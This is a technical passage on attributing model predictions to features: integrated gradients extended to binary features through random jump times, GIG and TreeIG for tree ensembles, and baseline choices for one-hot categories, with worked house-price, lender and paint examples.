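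Even so, Ward and colleagues prefer smooth movement for continuous features. They trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points with two strongly correlated features, then retrained it after adding 25 points scattered across the rest of the space. Attributions shifted toward one of the features, and the shift was larger for Shapley values than for a version of IG that handles trees. Switching one feature at a time takes the path into regions with few training points, so the model's outputs there depend heavily on which points the sample includes. They accept that half a player makes no sense in a sports team, but argue that most machine-learning features aren't like players. A jump path treats only the binary features like players, as either present or absent.

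### In what order to jump

When several binary features differ, the order in which they jump also affects their attributions. Suppose the lender approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor. If the job jumps first, it gets an attribution of 0 and the guarantor gets 1, and the opposite order swaps these values. No continuous feature changes in this example, so the jump times matter only because they set the order.

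Bank analysts have the same problem when they explain why two forecasts of credit losses differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* describes their usual method, walk analysis, which replaces one input at a time with its new value and reruns the forecast after each replacement. The inputs' shares always add up to the whole difference, but changing the order of the replacements can materially change each share.

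Hama and colleagues consider placing all $m$ jumps at the midpoint and averaging over their $m!$ possible orders, but they reject this because it would take exponential computation. Many orders pass through the same combinations of features, so if we store and reuse each prediction, we need only $2^m$ predictions at the midpoint rather than a separate set for each order, though that is still exponential.

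Placing every jump at the midpoint also distorts the attributions. For example, a model might multiply one continuous feature $x$ by 12 binary features, all 13 of which go from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until the last jump, when it rises to 1/2. Averaging over the possible orders of the jumps gives 1/2 to $x$ and 1/24 to each binary feature, even though the output is 0 if any one of the 13 features is 0. Interpolation and the Shapley value both give 1/13 to each feature.

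Spreading out the jumps corrects this. If the binary features jump at times $\tfrac1{13},\tfrac2{13},\dots,\tfrac{12}{13}$ in random order, the last one to jump gets 12/13 and $x$ gets the remaining 1/13. Over all orders, each feature gets 1/13 on average. Evenly spaced jumps give the same attributions as interpolation whenever the model is linear in its continuous features for every setting of the binary ones. For other models, such as $x^2b^2$, the attributions match only approximately.

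### Random jump times

The match becomes exact for every model if each binary feature jumps at a time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected attribution then equals IG on the multilinear interpolation, for both binary and continuous features.

To see why, we recode the binary features that differ so that 0 is the baseline value and 1 the target value. By time $t$, each has jumped with probability $t$, independently of the others. The binary features at time $t$ are therefore a random corner, drawn from the same distribution that defines the interpolated model $g$. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the point at time $t$ on the straight line from baseline to target.

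For a continuous feature $i$, the expected slope at time $t$ is an average over those coins, which is the slope of $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z(t),x_C(t)\bigr)\right] = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr).$$

Integrating over $t$ and multiplying by the feature's total change gives its IG attribution for $g$.

For a binary feature $j$, suppose that it jumps at time $t$. Each of the other binary features has jumped by then with probability $t$, so, as in the proof of Owen's theorem, the expected change in output is the slope $\partial g/\partial x_j$ at $\gamma(t)$. The jump time is uniform, so the expected attribution is

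$$\mathbb{E}[A_j] = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

which is the IG attribution of feature $j$ for $g$.

For $x^2b^2$, a jump at a random time $T$ attributes $T^2$ to $b$ and $1-T^2$ to $x$. These average 1/3 and 2/3, the same attributions as interpolation.

The argument works only if the jump times are independent. Suppose instead that all the binary features jump together at one random time, in random order. In the product of 13 features, $x$ then gets 1/2 on average, as it did when they all jumped at the midpoint.

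The argument also covers non-uniform jump times. If feature $j$ has jumped by time $t$ with probability $G_j(t)$, the expected attribution comes from a path method on $g$, along a path where $x_j=G_j(t)$ and the continuous features move as before. Choosing a distribution of jump times therefore means choosing a path through the interpolated model, and the uniform distribution gives the straight line.

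### The cost of a few random paths

Averaging the attributions from any number of independent random jump paths gives an unbiased estimate of IG on the interpolated model. Hama and colleagues' objection to the amount of computation therefore applies only to calculating the exact average over all jump paths.

Each path needs a prediction before and after each jump, plus gradients for the continuous features. With 12 binary features and 500 steps, one path takes 24 predictions and 500 gradients, compared with about 2 million predictions for exact interpolation. We can also divide the 500 gradients among 20 paths and compute 25 on each, at a random point within each of 25 equal steps. The estimate is still unbiased, and the total is 480 predictions plus the 500 gradients that casting also needs.

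If only one continuous feature changes, it gets the whole change in output between one jump and the next, because nothing else moves there. We therefore don't need gradients, and the method works with any model that returns a number. A path with 12 jumps takes 26 predictions, including those for the baseline and the target. If no continuous feature changes, each path makes the 12 jumps in a random order and takes 13 predictions.

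The number of paths we need depends on how much the attributions vary from path to path. For $x^2b^2$, the standard error of $b$'s attribution is 0.030 with 100 independent paths. It falls to 0.011 if we instead use 50 random paths and a mirror image of each, in which a feature that jumped at time $T$ jumps at $1-T$.

Many users already average attributions over a large number of baselines. They can draw one random jump path for each baseline, which adds no extra paths and still gives an unbiased estimate of the average.

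Owen sampling estimates the same quantity when no continuous feature changes, but it measures all the features' effects at a common value of $t$, and those effects needn't add up to the total change. Attributions from a jump path always add up if we integrate the gradients accurately. As Sun and Sundararajan note, averages over paths also satisfy completeness, so we can't use the usual completeness check to judge whether we have used enough paths. For the lender, a single path passes the check even though it gives 1 to one feature and 0 to the other. The variation between paths is a better way to judge whether there are enough.

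### Oceanic games

Game theorists studied this mixture of smooth movement and jumps long before anyone applied it to machine learning. In *Values of Large Games II*, which was circulating by 1961 and was published in 1978, Milnor and Shapley analysed votes in which a few major players control a sizable share and a continuum of minor players, called an "ocean", holds the rest. A continuous feature such as floor area is like the ocean, because each tiny increase has a negligible effect by itself, while a binary feature is like a major player, because it changes all at once.

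For example, suppose one large shareholder has 40% of the votes, many small shareholders share the other 60%, and a motion needs at least half. The small shareholders arrive steadily, and the large one arrives at a uniformly random time. The large shareholder decides the vote if between 10% and 50% of all votes have already arrived, which happens from $t=\tfrac16$ to $t=\tfrac56$, so its value is 2/3. Its value would be 1 if it always arrived at the midpoint and 0 if it always arrived at the start.

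In *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, Neyman (2001) describes how to extend such games to partial participation. A fraction of the ocean takes part, and each major player becomes an independent random variable equal to 0 or 1. The interpolated model uses the same construction.

The $x^2b^2$ example also has a counterpart in economics. Stancsics (2022), in *The value of being indispensable*, studies bargaining between one central firm and an ocean of small ones. A fraction $t$ of the small firms can produce $f(t)$ with the central firm and nothing without it. If the central firm's arrival time has distribution $G$, its value is

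$$\int_0^1 f(t)\,dG(t).$$

If $f(t)=t^2$ and the arrival time is uniform, the central firm gets 1/3 and the small firms share 2/3. Interpolation gives the same attributions to $b$ and $x$, respectively.

The usual axioms don't require a uniform arrival time. Hart (1973), in *Values of Mixed Games*, found that these games generally have infinitely many values, corresponding to different ways of placing the major players in the ocean. Neyman reports that, for a large class of smooth games, every value that satisfies the axioms is a mixture of the ones Hart found. A rule under which major players tend to arrive late can therefore satisfy completeness, linearity and symmetry, just as a uniform rule does.

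The best support for uniform arrival times comes from approximating the ocean with finitely many players. Fogelman and Quinzii proved in *Asymptotic Value of Mixed Games* (1980) that, for a class of these games, the value with uniform arrival times is the limit of ordinary Shapley values as the pieces of the ocean shrink. Shapiro and Shapley proved a related result for voting in *Values of Large Games, I* (1978). When a block of votes is split among many small players, the other players' values converge as the largest fragment shrinks.

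We can see the convergence by dividing $x$ into $n$ equal increments in the $x^2b^2$ example. Treat each increment as a separate player and put all $n+1$ players in random order. The number of increments that come before $b$ is equally likely to be any number $r$ from 0 to $n$, and $b$ then adds $(r/n)^2$. Its Shapley value is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{r=0}^{n}\left(\frac rn\right)^2 = \frac{2n+1}{6n}.$$

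This is 1/2 for one increment, 0.35 for 10 and 0.335 for 100, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of increments grows. The Shapley value and interpolation therefore give different results for $x^2b^2$ only because the Shapley value treats $x$ as a single player and interpolation treats it as many.

This makes uniform times a reasonable default, but using them assumes that a small increment of floor area and a whole swimming pool are equally likely to occupy any position in the order. Someone with reason to think pools usually come after most of the floor area could justify a different distribution. For example, if the probability that $b$ has jumped by time $t$ is $t^2$, then $b$ gets 1/2 instead of 1/3.

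### Restricting the path to possible inputs

Random jump paths pass through the same mixed inputs as interpolation, including the impossible applicant who defaulted without having a loan. But we can avoid this applicant by choosing a jump path that switches on the loan first. The approval probability then goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.1, so the loan gets an attribution of +0.2 and the default gets −0.6.

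The timing of the jump can also rule out impossible inputs. Suppose the baseline applicant has never borrowed and the target applicant owes \$20,000. If the loan feature jumps at the midpoint, the path first passes through applicants who owe up to \$10,000 but have never had a loan. If it jumps at the start, every applicant on the path who owes money has borrowed.

When we know how likely each change is in the real world, Ward and colleagues suggest choosing the path that follows the most probable sequence of steps from baseline to target. This more general rule would also put the loan before the default.

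*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* recommends either merging inputs that depend on each other or arranging them in a justified hierarchy. If we merge the loan and the default, they jump together and get a joint attribution of −0.4. This avoids the impossible applicant but no longer separates their effects. In a two-level hierarchy, all the features in one group jump before the next group starts. If no continuous features change, averaging over all such orders for 12 binary features in four groups of three takes at most 208 predictions instead of 4,096. Fewer predictions are needed because the attribution rule has changed, so the results generally differ from Shapley values.

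A fixed order also breaks the equality with interpolation and can treat similar features differently. It is easier to justify for a loan and a default, since the loan must come first, than for a pool and a garage. We can limit the asymmetry by drawing a random time for each binary feature, then swapping the times of the loan and the default if the default comes first.

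## Models that are themselves step functions

Many models for tabular data are decision trees or sums of trees, such as boosted ensembles, which often contain hundreds. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and returns the value stored at the leaf where the comparisons end. The output of a tree, or of a sum of trees, is therefore flat between thresholds and jumps at them.

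Plain IG fails on these models. Suppose a tree gives our two houses the same prices as before, 80 and 160:

| Floor area | No pool | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Under 140 m² | 80 | 90 |
| 140 m² or more | 140 | 160 |

The slope in each feature is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. IG averages these slopes, so area and the pool both get zero. Completeness fails because the attributions sum to zero while the model's output changes by 80.

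Estimating the slopes from small changes in the inputs doesn't make the method reliable. A small change usually crosses no threshold, so the estimated slope is zero, but if it does cross one, the estimate is enormous. Hentschel (2026) tested this in *TreeIG* on a one-feature tree with five thresholds, where the attribution should have been 1. The estimate was 0 with 5 points on the line, 1.155 with 20 or 100 points, and 1.008 with 1,000. For a boosted ensemble that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, the median gap between the attributions' sum and the true difference was 86% of that difference, even with 1,000 points.

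### Crediting each jump to a feature

*Generalized Integrated Gradients*, from researchers at the loan-underwriting technology company ZestFinance, extends IG to step functions. Its method, GIG, finds each point where the line from baseline to target crosses a threshold, and credits the jump in the output there to the feature with that threshold. It applies ordinary IG to any smooth stretches in between.

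For the two houses, the area reaches 140 square metres at $t=0.4$. The pool indicator is then 0.4, still below its threshold of 0.5, so the price jumps from 80 to 140 and area gets 60. At $t=0.5$ the pool indicator crosses its threshold, the price jumps to 160, and the pool gets 20. If the tree split on area at 160 square metres instead, the pool indicator would cross its threshold first and the pool would get 10, leaving 70 for area.

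In general, let $\gamma(t)$ be the point at time $t$ on the line, and let $T_i$ be the times when feature $i$ crosses one of its thresholds. If no two features cross at the same time, the attribution is

$$A_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,dt + \sum_{\tau\in T_i}\bigl[f(\gamma(\tau^+))-f(\gamma(\tau^-))\bigr],$$

where $\tau^-$ and $\tau^+$ are just before and just after the crossing, and the integral skips the jumps. For a pure tree the integral is zero.

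To justify this, we replace the step with a steep ramp in the same feature, apply IG, and make the ramp steeper. In the limit, the feature gets the whole jump, whatever path we take across it. This argument works only if the boundary depends on a single feature. If the output instead jumps where $3x_1+x_2$ exceeds 3, different smooth approximations can lead to different attributions. Ordinary trees have only single-feature thresholds, and the theorem in the GIG paper covers only these.

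GIG also handles mixtures of models. A lender might combine a boosted ensemble with a neural network and then convert the score into the applicant's rank among all applicants. The combined output still jumps at the trees' thresholds, so GIG credits each jump in rank to the feature that caused it.

### Several thresholds at once

If the tree splits on area at 150 square metres, both features cross their thresholds at $t=0.5$. Four flat regions, or cells, meet at that point, with prices of 80, 90, 140 and 160. GIG moves the features across one at a time and averages each feature's price change over the two orders, which gives 65 to area and 15 to the pool.

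When $k$ features cross together, $2^k$ cells meet. Let $v(S)$ be the output in the cell next to the crossing point where the features in $S$ have crossed and the others haven't. Feature $i$ gets

$$\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{j!\,(k-j-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad j=|S|.$$

These are the Shapley weights, applied in a tiny neighbourhood of one point. The GIG paper derives them cell by cell. With two features, area and pool, each gets 1/2 by symmetry for a function that is 1 only in the cell where both have crossed their thresholds. A function that is 1 wherever area has crossed its threshold covers this cell and one neighbour. It doesn't depend on the pool, so area gets 1 and the pool gets 0. Subtracting the first function's attributions from the second's shows that the neighbouring cell contributes 1/2 to area and −1/2 to the pool. Repeating the subtraction gives the weights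 for any number of features.

The ZestFinance researchers didn't expect the $2^k$ cells to be a practical problem, because they typically saw no more than a few simultaneous crossings in a thousand. Continuous features rarely cross their thresholds at the same time, but yes/no features easily can. Google's *Exact splitter for binary classification with numerical features* describes a standard way to choose a threshold, which is to sort a feature's values and test the midpoints between consecutive ones. The only midpoint for a 0/1 feature is 0.5, so every such feature that switches, in either direction, reaches its threshold at $t=\tfrac12$.

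GIG therefore becomes the midpoint jump averaged over all orders, which Hama and colleagues rejected because it takes too much computation. With 12 yes/no features, 4,096 cells meet at the midpoint. If only the yes/no features change, the result is exactly the Shapley value. Ward and colleagues regard this as a strength of GIG, since one method then covers both continuous features and features that, like players in a game, are either in or out. If continuous features change too, GIG has the distortion caused by putting every jump at the midpoint.

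For a plain sum of trees, linearity lets us avoid exponential computation by applying the leaf formula for Shapley values to each tree separately. This fails if the sum then goes through a rank conversion or a neural network, because features in different trees interact. Ward and colleagues suggest sampling the cells in such cases. Their published tree algorithm leaves out simultaneous crossings, so it needs to be extended to handle yes/no features that all split at 0.5.

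### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

The GIG paper starts from completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. It announces three new axioms but lists four:

- *Strong symmetry*: if two models are the same except that features $i$ and $j$ have swapped roles, then $i$ gets in one model what $j$ gets in the other, provided the model is continuous between baseline and target.
- *Insensitivity to remote change*: only the model's outputs near the path affect the attributions.
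- *Insensitivity to constant variables*: a feature with the same value in the baseline and the target gets zero.
- *Reflexivity*: exchanging the baseline and the target reverses the sign of every attribution.

The paper's main theorem is that GIG is the only method that satisfies all of these axioms for models with single-feature thresholds. But the axioms as printed contradict each other. For the model $x_1+x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and target $(1,2)$, linearity, dummy and completeness require attributions of 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, but symmetry requires equal attributions because swapping the features never changes the output. We can repair this by applying symmetry only when the two features have equal baseline values and equal target values.

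The proof also relies on the 2017 claim that IG is the only symmetric path method for smooth models, which holds only with further axioms. So the paper goes too far when it calls GIG's attributions "objective, not subjective" in contrast to Shapley values.

Insensitivity to remote change is the axiom that causes trouble for yes/no features. If only such features change, every point on the line except its two ends is an interior point. The axiom requires attributions to depend on the model's behavior at those points and not at the other corners, even though a corner can represent a real applicant, such as one with a job and no guarantor.

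### Where the thresholds lie

Suppose the lender's rule is a tree that tests for a job, then for a guarantor, and returns 1 only if the applicant has both. If both thresholds are 0.5, the two features cross them at the same point on the path, and each gets an attribution of 1/2.

Moving the job's threshold to 0.3 changes no valid prediction, because every applicant has a 0 or a 1 for the job. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the job crosses its threshold at $t=0.3$, but the output stays at 0 because the guarantor is still below 0.5. The output jumps to 1 when the guarantor crosses at $t=0.5$, so the job gets an attribution of 0 and the guarantor gets 1. A job threshold of 0.499 has the same effect, while one of 0.501 gives the whole attribution to the job.

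Smooth models have a similar weakness under casting, but their attributions change gradually as the model's interior values change, while a step function's attributions switch abruptly. Hentschel notes that any threshold between 0 and 1 splits the observed data the same way, and that its location has no real meaning for a binary feature. This is harmless for one feature on its own, but when features interact, the locations of their thresholds determine which feature crosses last. In the lender's tree, that feature receives all the attribution.

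Training methods that test only midpoints never produce a threshold of 0.3, but extremely randomized trees can, because they draw each threshold at random between the lowest and highest values in the data. Both the GIG paper and Ward and colleagues used forests of these trees in their experiments. A single tree gives all the credit to either the job or the guarantor, with equal probability. Each tree draws its own thresholds, and for a yes/no feature the draw doesn't affect which splits the tree chooses. So if only yes/no features change, the expected attributions over these draws are the Shapley values, by the same argument as for random jump times. With 100 trees that all encode the lender's rule, the standard error of the job's share is 0.05.

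An average baseline also makes the inputs cross their thresholds at different points on the path. Suppose 30% of applicants have a job, 10% have a guarantor, and the baseline is $(0.3, 0.1)$. The job rises from 0.3 to 1 and reaches 0.5 at $t=0.29$, while the guarantor reaches 0.5 at $t=0.44$ and gets all the credit. If 29% had a guarantor instead of 10%, the guarantor would still get all the credit, because it would be slightly rarer than a job. Hentschel says that ties are generally rare and that the choice of rule seldom matters much. The Ames study used the average house as its baseline, which would break most ties.

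If exactly half of all applicants have a job, the average baseline lies on the threshold. According to an earlier version of the *TreeIG* page on PyPI, scikit-learn and LightGBM send such a value down the lower branch, while XGBoost sends it down the upper one, so only XGBoost would treat the average applicant as employed.

We can remove the dependence on thresholds by averaging over many runs. Before each run, we draw a new threshold for each yes/no feature, uniformly between 0 and 1, and use it in every tree that splits on that feature. If the baseline is a real applicant, each run follows a random jump path, so the average converges to IG on the multilinear interpolation.

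### Exact sums for large ensembles

For a pure tree ensemble, GIG reduces to a sum of jumps, which Hentschel's TreeIG computes exactly. For each tree, it computes when the line would reach each threshold and discards thresholds in branches that the line never enters. It evaluates the tree just before and just after each remaining crossing, and adds the jump to the total for the feature that the threshold splits on. It then sums these totals over the trees. The computation grows with the number of predictions to explain, the number of trees and the average computation per tree.

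The Ames data contain 2,930 houses and 80 features, which become 292 columns once the categories are coded as numbers. TreeIG took 0.0082 seconds to explain the predictions for all the houses, and TreeSHAP, a fast Shapley method for trees, took 0.033 seconds. Numerical IG with 1,000 points took 2,764 seconds for only 100 houses. Hentschel says this is about 2,700 times as long as TreeIG took, but the reported times imply about 340,000 times. TreeIG and TreeSHAP compute different quantities, but they ranked the features almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

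A variant of TreeIG needs only the model's predictions. It evaluates the model at $M$ points on the line to find the $Q$ intervals where the output changes. In each interval, it moves the $p$ features one at a time to see which one reproduces the jump. This takes about $M+Qp$ predictions per explanation, or about $M+41{,}000$ when $Q=140$ and $p=292$. When one feature clearly causes each jump, a binary search over groups of features reduces the number of tests per jump from $p$ to roughly $\log_2 p$.

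This search fails on the lender's tree when both thresholds are at 0.5. Moving either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so neither reproduces the jump. Hentschel handles interacting splits by using a finer grid to separate the crossings, but no grid can separate simultaneous crossings. Dividing the jump equally between the two features preserves completeness, and here it also matches the Shapley value.

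The accompanying software supports regression trees and boosted models from scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM. PyPI's *TreeIG* page for the September 2026 release says the exact version doesn't handle missing values or splits on unordered categories. For classifiers, it explains the raw score rather than the probability. The page also warns that passing the completeness check doesn't prove the numerical version credited the right features.

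TreeIG attributions approach those of ordinary IG as the trees approach a smooth function. Hentschel fitted boosted trees to $\sin(x_1)+\tfrac12x_2^2+\tfrac34x_1x_2$ and compared the attributions with the exact IG values. With five single-split trees, the correlations were 0.81 for $x_1$ and 0.70 for $x_2$. With 200 trees of depth 4 and an average of 140 crossings per line, both were 0.99. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (Wycoff, 2024) instead estimates the gradient of the underlying smooth function from the fitted tree, so that gradient-based methods can be used again. Both results make sense for a continuous input such as floor area, but not for a binary input such as the presence of a pool, which has no underlying smooth function for the tree to approximate.

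### Experiments with GIG

The ZestFinance researchers tested GIG on 20,000 points arranged in two interlocking moons, with a third feature added. They made three versions of the data, in which this feature was pure noise, an equal mixture of noise and the correct answer, or the correct answer itself, and trained a boosted ensemble of 25 trees on each. GIG gave the feature essentially no credit when it was noise, some of the credit when it was the mixture, and all of it when it was the correct answer. This is a useful check of the software but a weak test of the method, since any attribution method that satisfies the completeness and dummy axioms should come close to passing.

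In another test, 50 trees were trained to predict which of two overlapping ovals a point came from. GIG's attributions clustered more clearly than TreeSHAP's into three groups, one for the overlap and one for the rest of each oval. According to the paper, this suggests that GIG captures the data's structure better, but clearer clusters don't necessarily mean that the attributions are more faithful to the model.

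The third experiment used forest-cover data with yes/no columns for soil type and wilderness area. It applied GIG to an ensemble of 100 randomized trees, a neural network, and combinations of the two, with and without conversion to ranks. In the neural network, the conversion raised elevation's credit from 76% to 95% of the top feature's. The correct attributions were unknown, so the experiment shows that GIG runs on mixed models but not that it credits the right features.

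### Comparing GIG with the Shapley value

The version of IG that Ward and colleagues compared with Shapley values was GIG, which all of them had helped to develop. They designed their test so that the two methods would disagree. Of the 600 original points, they drew 300 around $(0,0)$ and 300 around $(1,1)$, with both clouds stretched along the diagonal. The true probability of belonging to class 2 was

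$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\bigl(8\,(x_2-h(x_1))\bigr),\qquad h(x_1)=1-x_1-(4x_1-2)^{11}.$$

They trained a forest of randomized trees and explained its predictions at 20 points on the diagonal, using the 600 points as baselines. Both methods credited the two features about equally. A gap appeared when the researchers added 25 scattered points, and it grew as they added more. With 100 extra points, the Shapley value gave the first feature more than twice the credit of the second for some predictions, and with 200 the ratio reached about 6. GIG's attributions changed much less.

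The Shapley values were sensitive because the data off the diagonal were sparse, but not all of the change was noise. The true probability is practically 0 at the corners $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and practically 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the Shapley values of the true function are therefore 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, while IG gives 0.503 and 0.497. The extra points gave the forest more data away from the diagonal, and its Shapley values moved toward the correct ones.

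Ward and colleagues don't declare either method better. They recommend the straight line when nothing else suggests a path, because it usually stays closer to the data. This reason doesn't apply to yes/no features. Thousands of real applicants may have a job or a guarantor but not both, which puts them at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ doesn't pass through either point.

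## Categories coded as columns of zeros and ones

Some features, such as colour, have more than two values and no natural order. One-hot coding gives each colour its own column, which contains 1 for inputs of that colour and 0 for all others. If paint comes in red, blue and green, a red tin is $(1,0,0)$ and a blue tin is $(0,1,0)$. The three columns form a block, and a block is valid only if exactly one of its columns is 1.

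A few categorical features can produce many columns. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used mushroom data in which 22 categorical features became 120 columns. DNA models use a block of four columns, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, at every position in a sequence.

With casting, the straight line from red to blue is $(1-t,\,t,\,0)$. At $t=0.3$ the tin is coded as 0.7 red and 0.3 blue. The training data contain only tins of a single colour, so this point doesn't represent purple paint. The numbers in the block add up to 1 all along the line, but only the two ends are valid inputs.

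### How a change of colour splits between columns

Suppose a linear model prices a tin at \$10, plus \$2 for red, \$5 for blue or \$20 for green. The baseline is a red tin and the target is a blue one. The red column goes from 1 to 0, so IG gives it −2. The blue column goes from 0 to 1, so IG gives it 5. The two attributions add up to the \$3 difference in price.

The split between −2 and 5 depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, so we can't interpret the −2 as the effect of not being red and the 5 as the effect of being blue. Every tin has exactly one colour, so we can add $c$ to every colour weight and subtract $c$ from the constant without changing the price of any tin. The attributions are then $-2-c$ and $5+c$. With $c=-2$ the blue column gets the whole difference, and with $c=-5$ the red column does. Only the sum over the block is the same for every $c$.

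Biologists have studied this ambiguity in models of DNA and proteins. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls it a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change in a model's parameters that leaves all its predictions the same. For DNA sequences of 200 letters, a linear model with one weight per letter and position has 200 gauge freedoms. Adding a weight for every pair of letters at every pair of positions raises the number to 139,500.

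To interpret individual weights, we have to choose a convention. The zero-sum gauge makes the weights in each block add up to zero, which gives −7, −4 and 11 for the three colours and a constant of 19. The wild-type gauge measures every weight from a reference category. With red as the reference, the weights are 0, 3 and 18. Posfai and colleagues point out that the difference between two weights in the same block doesn't depend on the convention. The software in *Gaugefixer* (2026) converts models from one convention to another.

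Weight decay also selects one version of the model, but not necessarily one that gives sensible column attributions. If we penalize the colour weights but not the constant, the smallest weights that reproduce the prices are the ones that sum to zero. Changing red to blue then gives +7 to the red column and −4 to the blue column, although blue paint costs more than red. If the shop had never sold green paint, each column would get +1.5. The split between red and blue therefore depends on the price of green, even though neither tin is green.

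### Which baseline to use

Many users take all zeros as the baseline, which represents a tin with no colour. *Interpretable deep learning reveals the role of an E-box motif* (2024), a study of mutations in antibody genes, used a matrix of zeros as the baseline for 15-letter DNA sequences because the input was binary. In the paint model, the blue column then gets $5+c$ and the other columns get zero, so even the sum over the block depends on $c$. Completeness still holds, but the price at the baseline, $10-c$, isn't the price of any tin.

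Choosing a baseline with a near-zero score, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model has a second block for the finish, matt or gloss. We can add $c$ to every colour weight and subtract $c$ from both finish weights. The constant and the prediction for all zeros stay the same, but $c$ moves from finish to colour in every attribution.

Other baselines remove the dependence on $c$ in the linear model. The table gives colour's total attribution for a blue tin when 50% of tins are red, 30% are blue and 20% are green.

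| Baseline | Colour's attribution |
|---|---|
| All zeros | $5+c$ |
| Red, the most common colour | 3 |
| An "unknown" colour with weight $u$ | $5-u$ |
| The average over all tins | −1.5 |

A real category is the easiest baseline to explain, since the attribution compares two tins that could exist. The most common category is a reasonable default, but if that is red, every red tin gets an attribution of zero for colour.

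An "unknown" category works if the training data contain enough inputs with a missing colour. Otherwise the model has no basis for predicting their prices. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, reserve an "unknown" code for categories that don't appear in the training data. Such a code would make a poor baseline, because the model learns nothing about it. *Improved CRISPR/Cas9 off-target prediction with DNABERT and epigenetic features* (2025) uses as its baseline the code for padding, which fills unused positions in a sequence. Padding occurs in ordinary inputs, but it means that a position has no letter, rather than that the letter is unknown.

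The average tin is half red, 0.3 blue and 0.2 green. These shares add up to 1, so $c$ cancels, but the average is still a mixture, and the data don't determine what price a nonlinear model gives it. We can avoid a mixed baseline by drawing real tins as baselines and averaging the attributions. Red baselines give 3, blue ones 0 and green ones −15, so the average is again −1.5. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes expected gradients, which does this efficiently by drawing a new baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input for each gradient. The article adds that this may only postpone the choice of baseline, because users now have to choose a distribution of baselines.

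DNA researchers often shuffle the sequence they want to explain, which produces valid baselines with a similar composition. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* (2026) used ten shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines and left masked stretches in place, so those stretches received zero attribution. *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning* (2026) reported results with both all zeros and the training set as the background.

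### Full, drop-one and integer codes

Statisticians often drop one column from each block because the others determine it. If we drop red, a red tin is $(0,0)$, a blue tin is $(1,0)$ and a green tin is $(0,1)$. The paint model then has a constant of 12 and weights of 3 for blue and 18 for green. With a red baseline and a blue input, integrated gradients gives the blue column 3, the same as the block sum under full coding.

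This also holds for nonlinear models if we rewrite the same model in the new columns. Write $r$, $b$ and $g$ for the red, blue and green columns. Under drop-one coding, $r$ becomes $1-b-g$, so the chain rule gives a slope in $b$ of

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial r}.$$

If drop-one coding omits the red column, the blue column's attribution for a change from red to blue equals the sum of the red and blue attributions under full coding. The argument works only for a baseline whose columns add up to 1 under full coding. An all-zeros baseline doesn't qualify, because it means no colour under full coding but red under drop-one coding. Two networks trained separately on the two codings could also give different attributions, because their outputs could differ at mixtures of colours.

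Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, prove a related result for any group of features. IG's total for the group stays the same under every invertible affine recoding, which replaces the features with weighted sums of them plus constants. Their example is a credit model with two features, the number of payments less than three months late and the number more than three months late. A lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. For one applicant, IG gives late payments 0.8 of the change in output under both codings. The two features' Shapley values add up to about 1/2 under the first coding and 2/3 under the second.

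Integer codes, by contrast, put the categories on a single line. If software numbers the colours alphabetically, blue is 0, green is 1 and red is 2, so the line from red to blue passes through green. When only the colour changes, completeness still guarantees the right total, but passing through green becomes a problem when another feature changes too.

Suppose an order costs \$2 per litre for red paint, \$5 for blue and \$20 for green. The baseline is one litre of red and the target is two litres of blue, so the cost rises from \$2 to \$10. With one-hot columns, the price per litre rises steadily from \$2 to \$5 along the path. It averages \$3.50, so IG attributes 3.5 to the quantity and 4.5 to the colour. If we instead number the colours alphabetically and interpolate the price linearly between those numbers, the price per litre rises from \$2 to \$20 and then falls to \$5. It averages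 \$11.75, so IG attributes 11.75 to the quantity and −3.75 to the colour. The colour's attribution is negative because the path passes through green, even though blue costs more than red for any quantity. If we number the colours in the order red, blue, green, the attributions return to 3.5 and 4.5.

### Drawing and switching whole categories

One-hot columns with a valid baseline are therefore better than integer codes, but casting them still relies on mixtures. Let $q$ be the quantity in litres, and add a term to the cost of an order:

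$$(2r+5b+20g)\,q + d\,r\,b\,q.$$

No tin is both red and blue, so the added term is zero for every real order. But it still moves an attribution of $d/6$ from colour to quantity when the gradients are integrated along the line from one litre of red to two litres of blue. With $d=27$, the attribution to colour is zero and the full 8 is attributed to quantity.

Multilinear interpolation of the individual columns doesn't correct this. It treats red and blue as separate yes/no features, so it also uses tins that are both red and blue and tins that are neither. Halfway along the line, each impossible case has a weight of 1/4. When one category changes, impossible blocks have a third of the weight on average over the whole line. When ten change, about 90% of the weight is on inputs with at least one impossible block.

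Drawing one category per block solves this. At time $t$, each block that changes takes its target category with probability $t$ and its baseline category otherwise, independently of the other blocks. The interpolated model is the expected output over these draws. All other categories have probability zero, so their number doesn't affect the result. In the paint example, the added term disappears and the attributions are 4.5 for colour and 3.5 for quantity for any $d$.

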